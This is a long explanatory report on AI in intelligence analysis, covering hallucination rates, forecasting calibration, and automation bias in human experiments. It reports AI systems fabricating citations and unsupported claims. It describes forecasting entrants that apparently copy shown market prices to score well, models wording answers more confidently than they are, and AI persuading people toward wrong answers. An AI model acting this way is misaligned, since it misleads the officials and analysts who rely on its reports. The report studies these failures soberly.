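Summaries of long documents are the closest public equivalent of an analyst's report. Vectara, a company that sells AI search software, expanded its hallucination leaderboard in November 2025 to more than 7,700 articles, some over 20,000 words long. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each made claims the article did not support in more than 10 percent of their summaries. Another AI model graded the summaries, and the count does not distinguish fabrications from misreadings.

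*AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar, 2025) tested eight AI search tools by giving them passages from news articles and asking for the headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60 percent of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Grok 3, the worst performer, often gave links to pages that did not exist.

A working link can also fail to support the sentence it is attached to. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, compared models' answers to medical questions with the pages they cited. Even GPT-4o with web search, one of the better systems, made many statements that its sources did not support. Some of those statements may still have been true, so the finding does not show how often the answers were wrong.

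The best figure on missing context comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters graded about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent, most often with sourcing.

Wrong inferences are the hardest errors to count because graders have to agree on what the evidence supports. The clearest example is from Huyut's test of sanctions alerts, in which Qwen sometimes described a match correctly and then dismissed it.

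| Kind of error | What the test counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Grok 3's links that led to an error page | 77% (154 of 200) |
| Misreading or poor sourcing | GPT-4o's statements that the cited page did not support | About 30% |
| Wrong inference | Listed people whom Qwen dismissed despite describing the match correctly | 1.5% (17 of 1,097) |
| Missing context | Assistants' news answers with a significant lack of context | 14% |

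Three of the four rows describe systems from 2025, and current models probably do better. The low error rate for inference, 1.5 percent, comes from a narrow task with written rules and two facts to compare. Working out the purpose of a ship's cargo is much harder, so that rate doesn't show how often a chatbot would get it wrong.

Even a low error rate per sentence can produce many faulty reports. If a model gets 98 percent of its statements right and errors occur independently, a report with 40 statements has about a 45 percent chance (0.98^40) of being free of errors, so more than half of such reports would contain at least one. If errors cluster, fewer reports are affected, but each of those has more errors. Most of the errors would be trivial, but in the ship report the main conclusion was wrong.

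### How often people get it wrong

These figures would be easier to interpret alongside the error rate of analysts working without AI, but the agencies do not publish one. The nearest recent evidence is a CIA review of its own work. According to the CIA (2026), director John Ratcliffe ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports on 20 February 2026 because he judged that they fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of politics. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade. An internal review led by Ellis, the deputy director who announced the AI programme, agreed.

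Nineteen out of "hundreds" could be about 2 to 10 percent, but this range is not a human error rate. The CIA did not say how the board chose which reports to read. It also counted retractions and revisions together, and did not identify any false statement in the 19. A report can be accurate but still biased, for instance because its authors chose an unimportant subject to please a particular audience.

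The review could itself be accused of political bias. The president appoints the board's members, so calling its work "independent" is an overstatement. The CIA judged the three reports it released against "the President’s expectations" of impartiality. Those reports covered women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic, all politically contested subjects in the United States. The CIA could answer that a report's subject does not excuse poor analysis, and that an agency should correct its record whoever is president. To settle the matter, a reader would need the detailed findings on all 19 reports, including any reviewer's dissent, and similar reports that the board left alone.

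The review does show that mistakes by people can stay on file for years. The three released reports date from 2015, 2020 and 2021, so if they were as bad as Ratcliffe believes, the CIA took between four and eleven years to withdraw them. Officials caught the false report on the Chinese ship before anyone boarded the vessel, but only because the report was about to trigger an operation. An error that triggers no operation, such as one in a background paper on Larkmoor, might stay on file as long as the CIA reports did.

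An older case is a closer match for the ship episode. In October 2002, most US intelligence agencies judged that aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for uranium centrifuges. Specialists at the Department of Energy disagreed, and investigators concluded after the invasion that the tubes were for conventional rockets. The analysts drew the wrong inference from real evidence without using a chatbot, but they left a written argument that the specialists could challenge. In the ship episode, one analyst worked through the reasoning with a chatbot, and readers of the report saw only the result.

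### Ratcliffe's case for speed

Ratcliffe accepts that AI will make mistakes. He said, "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech," and added that no such approach exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). The CIA plans to experiment and correct its course as it goes. Officials who favour rapid adoption also argue that the United States might one day have to fight China, and that an opponent with better AI could stay a step ahead.

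The argument that delay does harm is correct, and no scandal reveals that harm. In a hypothetical example, an agency intercepts 10,000 messages, 50 of which matter, and its analysts have time to read 2,000. If they pick at random, they will find about 10 of the 50. A model that scans all 10,000 might flag 500, including 40 of the important ones. Its precision is only 8 percent, but the analysts can read all 500 originals in a quarter of the time and find four times as many important messages. Without the model, about 40 important messages would go unread instead of 10.

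That benefit comes from searching, however, and analysts would keep it even if they checked every message before writing. In the ship episode, the chatbot supplied the conclusion, and no one went back to the manifest until aircraft were reportedly in the air. Checking the manifest would have taken little time compared with preparing to board the ship. Ratcliffe's case is therefore strong for using AI to find material, but weaker for leaving its conclusions unchecked.

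The senators' standard, by contrast, is too strict. They wrote that tradecraft should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". Analysts have never met that standard with their own errors, and an agency that took it literally could not use AI to write anything. A more workable rule would require more checking for reports that could have more serious consequences. A summary of newspapers could go out after a quick read, but someone would have to read the source before the agency sent out a claim that could lead to an armed boarding.

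Agencies also have to find errors before they can correct them. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. If one command discovers that its chatbot misreads cargo lists, another may keep using a similar one. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school which found that people who use language models tend to check the results less over time. The CIA has not published how many errors its 300 projects produced or how it found them, so outsiders cannot judge whether its corrections are keeping up with the errors.

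## Do AI probability estimates match what happens?

The CIA plans to give its analysts AI "co-workers" that would help draft key judgements, which usually contain a word such as "likely". Readers who act on that word need to know how often judgements labelled "likely" turn out to be true. Researchers have measured this for human analysts in Canada, and they have plenty of data on AI forecasts of public events, but no agency is known to have published calibration figures for its own AI systems.

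### What "likely" means in an intelligence report

US analysts take their probability words from Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which the UK government says grew out of one that Defence Intelligence developed in the early 2000s. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current British ranges.

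| US terms | US range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
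| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The US and UK probability scales differ most near the middle. A 42 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale but a "realistic possibility" on the UK one, so anyone who asks a language model to use these words has to tell it which scale to follow.

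The British government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise. But verbal estimates are harder to score. By the directive's standard, an American analyst is calibrated whether 57 percent or 78 percent of their "likely" judgements come true.

The US and Britain both distinguish likelihood from analytic confidence. The US directive forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence, so an analyst with low confidence in a "very likely" judgement would have to say so in a separate sentence. British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after assessing their information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. The US directive gives no such criteria, and research from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence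 staff, found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive had never defined them.

No single outcome can prove a confidence rating right or wrong. But the British guidance treats confidence partly as a sign of how easily a judgement might change. An agency could test this by checking whether its high-confidence judgements change less than its low-confidence ones as new reports arrive.

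It is also unclear how closely analysts follow the scale. A contributor to the national security news site The Cipher Brief, who had written and edited thousands of assessments, recalled that only a "tiny percentage" used the directive's framework. That is one person's memory, but it suggests that "likely" in an older American report may not mean 55 to 80 percent.

### How well human analysts do

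Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian strategic intelligence unit wrote between March 2005 and December 2011. Each forecast expressed its probability in both words and numbers, such as "very unlikely" and 1 in 10. Subject experts then determined what had happened.

If anything above 50 percent counts as a "yes", the analysts were right 94 percent of the time. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between probability and outcome, was 0.074. The score breaks down into three parts:

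0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

Forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts lowered this by 0.182 by distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, a skill called discrimination. Miscalibration added a penalty of 0.016. The square root of that penalty, about 12.7 percentage points, is the typical gap between the probabilities the analysts gave and how often the events happened.

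The Canadian analysts were underconfident. A calibration curve plots stated probability against observed frequency, and perfect calibration produces a straight diagonal. The analysts' curve was S-shaped because events they called improbable happened even less often than they had said, and events they called probable happened more often. Mandel and Barnes tried a correction that changed a stated 75 percent to 90 percent. The underconfidence was greater on hard questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers, which looks like professional caution. Even so, the analysts gave few forecasts near the middle of the scale, between 40 and 60 percent.

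The headline score leaves out the vaguest forecasts. About a fifth of the numeric forecasts had no clear outcome, and when Mandel and Barnes gave these partial marks, the score worsened to 0.090. Other forecasts used only words like "could" or "might", and treating these as fifty-fifty gave a score of 0.097. Both scores are still good. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence and no sign that easy topics explained the result. But only 2,013 of those forecasts, just over half, were precise enough to score.

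A much larger study found, by contrast, that national security officials were overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements the officials gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true only about 60 percent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). The officials were especially prone to false positives, meaning that they too often believed statements that were false. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly.

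The difference in calibration probably comes from the task. Friedman's officials were students at military colleges answering survey questions they had not chosen, while the Canadians were specialists who wrote about their own subjects and chose which forecasts to make. An AI system that drafts finished assessments should therefore be compared with the Canadians, and one that answers a busy official's questions with Friedman's officials, who were right about 60 percent of the time when they said 90 percent.

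### Getting a probability from a language model

Suppose an analyst gives a language model Larkmoor's file and asks whether the company is a front for the exchange house. The three common ways to measure how sure the model is can produce three different numbers.

The analyst's software can read the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word) as it writes. If the model gives "yes" 0.72 and "no" 0.18, with the rest spread over words like "possibly", the implied chance is 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.18), or 80 percent. This takes a single run. But many commercial services do not reveal the probabilities, and a model that reasons at length has usually produced its answer before it reaches the final word, so the figure is close to 100 percent regardless of the evidence.

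The analyst can also ask the model for a number. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this with the simple bots it uses to compare models. It prompts them to note how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and then to give a percentage. The method works with any chatbot, but the percentage is generated text and may not match the model's underlying word probabilities.

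The analyst can also ask the model the same question twenty times and count how often the answers agree. If sixteen answers are "yes", agreement is 80 percent. For longer answers, software first has to group those that mean the same thing, such as "a front company" and "a company acting for someone else". Repetition is good at exposing answers that the model makes up on the spot, because these tend to vary, but it cannot expose a consistent mistake. For example, if the informant in the file lied, all twenty answers may repeat the lie.

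Forecasting systems often combine methods of getting a probability from a model by collecting several stated estimates and taking the median. Calibration figures for one method do not apply to another, so a vendor who claims that a model is calibrated should be able to say which method its figures are based on.

### How training for approval changes the numbers

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and this stage favours calibration. The penalty for each word in the text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If "yes" comes next in 70 of 100 similar passages, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent.

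Developers then train the model on human preferences. People compare answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind people prefer. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for 70 of 100 similar questions, and the model cannot tell which ones. If raters prefer correct answers, the model does best by always answering "yes", which is right 70 percent of the time. Answering "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent would be right only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The training therefore pushes the probability of the word "yes" towards 100 percent while accuracy stays at 70 percent. Raters may also prefer firm answers to hedged ones, which would inflate the probabilities that the model states in its answers.

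The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) gives the classic example of post-training making a model less calibrated. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the word probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers and its accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 points after.

The loss of calibration was mostly in word probabilities, and later work found partial workarounds. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) showed that the confidence estimates ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated in their answers were usually better calibrated than their word probabilities, often with about half the error. In 2024 OpenAI tested newer models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The models' stated confidence rose with their accuracy but remained too high. When the researchers instead asked each question 100 times, the share of identical answers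 from o1-preview, an early reasoning model, roughly matched how often those answers were right.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, provides more recent evidence from forecasting. It reports that a simple statistical correction reduced bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 across two quarterly tournaments. The original probabilities must therefore have been systematically off. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds an AI forecaster, still finds that such forecasters are "sometimes too confident in their reasoning". Preference training therefore does not permanently ruin a model's calibration, but a model's first estimate may need adjusting.

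### Forecasts of real events

By mid-2026, the best AI systems were forecasting public events about as well as the best human forecasters. A year earlier, they had been clearly behind.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and counts of armed clashes, and half from "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. All the questions are about future events, so a model can't have read the answers in its training text.

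In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, with a Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). In April 2026, the best AI scored about 0.059 on market questions and the superforecasters 0.039, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. These systems came from xAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Cassi AI. Cassi's system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for news, and combines the forecasts of several models, was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

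The superforecasters still held first place overall that month. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores to a scale on which forecasting 50% for every question earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* reports scores of 69.3 for the superforecasters and 67.7 for the company's own Foresight-v3, equivalent to Brier scores of roughly 0.094 and 0.104.

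Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, objects to the comparison because the superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* likens the comparison to a race that one side left two years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

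A more damaging objection is that some entrants see the current market price along with a market question and may simply repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and in 26 of 122 cases it submitted the exact price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated the scores of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none demonstrably beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A model that repeats a good price will look well calibrated, but an agency that buys it will mostly ask questions that have no market price.

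Metaculus has ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, which avoids relying on a fixed human baseline. The bots can't see the humans' forecasts. Metaculus compares the two teams on a logarithmic scale, where zero means equal performance and a negative score means the humans did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results of the seasons so far.

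| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically clear human win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots' score improved from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026. If the professionals had given the actual outcome an 80 percent chance, the first score would correspond to the bots giving it 69 percent and the second to 78 percent. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its margin of error runs from −4.87 to +2.37, which is too wide to show that the teams are equal but rules out a gap close to the previous year's.

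These teams consist of the ten best bots, most of them purpose-built. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and in summer four did. Metaculus's own best basic bot, GPT-5.1 with a news search, finished outside the top ten among bots. Adding weaker bots to the team did not help either, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in summer. The team that matched the professionals is therefore a different forecaster from the ordinary chatbot an official might use.

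Some papers claimed earlier that AI had matched superforecasters, based on tests using questions that had already been settled, a method called backtesting. One system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111. *AI forecasting in 2026* does not accept such results as proof, because a search engine may return an article written after the event. It also notes that AIA's live test covered only 64 markets, too few to tell whether the system's accuracy differed from that of the market consensus.

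None of these headline scores measures calibration separately. A system that gave a 76 percent probability to every event that later happened, and 24 percent to every event that didn't, would have a Brier score of 0.058, about level with the best AI on market questions in April. Yet it would be poorly calibrated, because the events it rated 76 percent likely would always happen. An official could interpret its estimates correctly only by knowing that it was underconfident. The published rankings don't show whether July's top systems have this problem.

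### Politics and war

Sanctions and intelligence officials care more about governments and armies than about share prices, but the public results barely separate these subjects. ForecastBench takes some questions from ACLED, a project that counts battles, riots and other political violence, but Epoch AI describes only overall, dataset and market scores. Metaculus lists geopolitics, politics, elections and nuclear risks among seventeen categories. If the 99 shared questions were spread evenly, each category would have about six, too few for a useful score.

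The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to the public, is closer to this report's subject. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI came third in one season, which had about fifty questions on topics including elections and a US attack on Iran. By de Neufville's count, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the following season as of 20 August. He calls such results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". With hundreds of entrants and about fifty questions, luck plays a large part in who comes third.

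Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) may lead to a better test of AI forecasts about politics. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares the probabilities from three commercial AI forecasters with those from Metaculus users and, for six events, experts. It publishes the reasoning along with the probabilities and keeps resolved questions visible, so anyone can score the forecasts later. The report does not yet include accuracy scores, and the forecasts were made in different weeks, which will favour the most recent ones.

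The claim that AI forecasts wars as well as experts do is, for now, extrapolated from mixed sets of questions. It may well be right for questions with long public records, such as whether clashes in a province will exceed last month's count, but there is less reason to believe it for a decision that one leader has yet to make.

### What happens to "likely" in a model's hands

A language model that helps with intelligence reports reads and writes other people's probability estimates more often than it makes its own. The evidence on how well models handle other people's estimates comes from models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do better.

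Belém and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), gave ten models sentences in which a speaker called something "probable" or "highly unlikely" and asked how probable the speaker thought it was. Most of the models gave estimates close to people's. But the models' estimates shifted depending on whether the statement was actually true, which should not have mattered because the question was about the speaker's belief. If a model's training text described Larkmoor's owner as a smuggler, the model might read an analyst's "likely" as stronger than the analyst intended.

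When a report is vague, people fill the gap with their own opinions, as AI programs do. In a US intelligence experiment, readers estimated the probabilities that written reports implied. *Too soon to tell*, a commentary on the experiment, points out that these estimates correlated strongly with the readers' own forecasts.

Models also choose words that do not match their own uncertainty. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compared how firmly models worded an answer with how consistently they gave it when asked again. The models tended to answer decisively even when their repeated answers contradicted one another. Asking them to hedge did not make their hedges match their uncertainty.

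The nearest evidence on AI summaries comes from scientific research. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Models often turned a limited finding ("the drug reduced symptoms in these patients") into a general one ("the drug reduces symptoms"). The odds of such a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts, and asking the models for accuracy did not fix the problem. No known study has repeated the experiment with the Directive 203 scale, but dropping "likely" from FinCEN's "likely shell company" would be the same kind of mistake.

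A summary can also overstate a probability while keeping every qualifier. For example, one report might find Larkmoor "likely" to be controlled by the exchange house, and another might find the exchange house "likely" to be working for the Revolutionary Guard. If each finding has a 70 percent chance of being true and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 49 percent. A summary stating that Larkmoor is "likely" working for the Guard through the exchange house would keep the analysts' word but raise the probability to at least 55 percent.

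The model may also merge likelihood with analytic confidence, turning "very likely, with low confidence" into "probably". The British study *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* recommended that the government's head of intelligence assessment write guidance on expressing uncertainty in reports to which AI has contributed. The UK government's existing *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* already direct analysts to explain any probability wording that does not come from the Yardstick. An agency could apply the same rule to a model's percentage by having the analyst record which of the three methods produced it.

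### From public questions to Larkmoor

Secret cases lack most of what makes AI good at public forecasting. De Neufville thinks the systems' main advantage is how much they can read in half an hour. One agent worked through Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files, and for another question it followed Vatican newsletters to find the Pope's travel plans. The public record on Larkmoor contains only a registration and a shared address. A model on a classified network could read the informant's report, but it would have no market price to use and few similar cases for estimating a base rate. Warren Hatch, chief executive of Good Judgment, says that machines rely on the past when data are sparse and conditions are changing. His company sells human forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in that view. Human analysts rely on the past too, though they may know things about an informant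 that no file records.

Secrecy also distorts measurements of calibration, because outcomes are known only for the cases that investigators pursue. Suppose a model gives each of 100 companies an 80 percent chance of being a front, and 60 of them are. Investigators pursue the 40 that look most suspicious and establish that 34 of them, or 85 percent, were fronts. Judged on those cases, the model appears slightly underconfident. Only 26 of the other 60 companies, or 43 percent, were fronts, but nobody learns this because those companies were never investigated.

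When events are rare, a program that always forecasts a probability of zero will have an excellent Brier score, and calibration is hard to check. Suppose a model assigns a 1 percent probability to each of 100 events, and three of them happen. The true rate might be three times the forecast, or the forecasts might be exactly right. Even if they were exactly right, three or more events would happen about 8 percent of the time. An agency that makes twenty such forecasts a year would need many years to tell which is true.

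Past frequencies are also a poor guide to events that have never happened before. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to one. One miss does not prove bad calibration, since events given a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

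Officials also want to know what will happen *if* OFAC designates Larkmoor, but the benchmarks mostly leave out conditional questions like this. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even a well-calibrated answer could lead officials to conclude wrongly that a designation would be useless. If OFAC tends to designate companies whose business is growing, a model could correctly predict that their payments will stay high afterwards, even if the designation has an effect. The institute is now testing cause and effect in *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

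Deliberate deception is the hardest case, because calibration is an average over many cases and an opponent can change which cases turn up. Suppose a model estimates a 10 percent chance that a trading company is a front if it has a website, a few employees and five years of accounts, because one in ten such companies in its records was a front. Larkmoor's owner learns that new companies attract attention, so buys an old tile importer and moves the oil money through it. If enough others do the same, three in ten such companies will be fronts, but the model will still estimate 10 percent. The Canadian analysts also faced deception, but Mandel and Barnes do not report the analysts' results on those cases separately.

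## Do analysts and officials trust AI too much?

A model's estimate about Larkmoor can help or harm only if somebody acts on it. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. People also reject advice they should trust, which researchers call under-reliance or algorithm aversion.

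### Two error rates

Experimenters observe what people do with AI advice, which surveys of trust don't show. Typically, a participant answers a question, receives advice and answers again. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the participant ends up agreeing with, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the participant ends up rejecting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls reliance appropriate only if people avoid both mistakes.

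One rate is not enough, as a hypothetical example shows. A model disagrees with an analyst's first opinion about 100 companies and is right about 80.

| Analyst's habit | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 20 |
| Accepts half, at random | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 50 |
| Checks the evidence | 5 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 13 |

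The analyst who accepts half the advice follows fewer wrong answers than the one who accepts all of it, but makes more than twice as many errors overall. Following a lot of wrong advice therefore doesn't prove that someone trusts the model too much. An analyst who can't tell good advice from bad does best by accepting all of it, as long as the model is right in more than half of their disagreements. If the model were right in only 30 of the 100 disagreements, accepting everything would produce 70 errors.

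### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, which was right about half the time, and participants could change their own. The instructions described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as extensively tested or still in testing.

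How often people changed their answers after AI advice depended on how much they knew about AI. The predicted rate was 20 percent for those with the least knowledge and experience, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people know its limits.

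These rates combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so the fall to 16 percent could reflect stubbornness instead of good judgement. But among participants who had done badly in practice, nearly 70 percent of the switches made by the most knowledgeable were improvements, compared with about half for the least knowledgeable, which suggests good judgement. The sample included few real experts, though, as only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

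In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets, who were training to be US Army officers and were not serving analysts. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results cover the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
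|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Rejected right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The percentages are shares of all rounds counted. In rounds where the advice was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues describe the counts as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44 percent of rounds, which would give about 519 rounds with any AI advice. The same calculation for the public gives about 1,580. The published counts almost match these totals, so they probably include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, many people counted as rejecting correct advice were right from the start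 and kept their answer.

The finding on wrong advice doesn't have this problem, because it includes only people who changed their answers. But it may reflect skill as much as trust. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following advice that is right half the time.

### Professionals and language models

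The closest experiment to real intelligence work involved 29 serving German soldiers, most of them on a master's course in intelligence and security. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave them 30 minutes and 50 news articles about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria. Fourteen soldiers used a tool based partly on a language model, which summarised articles and answered questions with references. The other fifteen used an ordinary keyword search.

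The soldiers with AI scored almost 60 percent higher when their answers were compared with those of seven experienced analysts who had no time limit. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. The gain was clearest on factual questions, such as who controlled the town, and was not statistically significant on questions that needed an argument. Nitzl and colleagues did not plant wrong advice, so the experiment shows that the tool was useful but does not show whether the soldiers would have noticed its mistakes.

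Experiments have tested whether doctors trust AI too much. In studies of practising physicians reviewed by Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion?*, readers of medical images became much less accurate when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A language model's errors also misled physicians who had taken training in AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

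Doctors often learn within days whether a diagnosis was right, but an analyst may never learn the truth about Larkmoor. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined what difference such feedback makes. Their participants were not intelligence professionals, and those in the first experiment were psychology students. Each participant answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. Some models argued for the right answer in every early conversation, and others always argued for the wrong one.

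When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable model persuaded them 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38 percent of the time and the unreliable one 48 percent. The participants evidently could not judge a model's reliability from its arguments alone. But the researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so an analyst who knows the subject might be harder to persuade.

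### Does AI sound too authoritative?

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, argued in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* in June 2026 that generative AI takes part in analysts' reasoning, unlike earlier tools such as satellites and databases, which gave them more information. A language model also frames the problem, proposes explanations and writes the argument. Pfaff warns that AI assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight, particularly under time pressure. She also expects junior analysts to learn less if AI replaces some of their discussions with mentors, and worries that analysts will converge on the most common interpretation. Her short essay reports no new experiment.

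There is good evidence that AI can be persuasive. Jones and colleagues found that talking with a language model changed more minds than just being told which answer was correct. In another of their experiments, AI advisers persuaded people 83 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for human advisers.

Persuasion by AI can also correct people's mistakes. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent after they read an AI's analysis. The most harmful model, a small one, changed people's answers from right to wrong in 6.6 percent of cases. Fluent text also doesn't always increase an AI's influence. In *From Text to Trust*, which tested AI predictions of people's incomes and of whether offenders would reoffend, adding an analysis written by a language model did not significantly change participants'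 accuracy or how much they relied on the predictions.

Some evidence from medicine supports Pfaff's concern about skills. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors who had become used to AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they later did without it, down from 28.4 percent before they started using AI. The study compared two periods, so something else that changed between them may have contributed to the drop.

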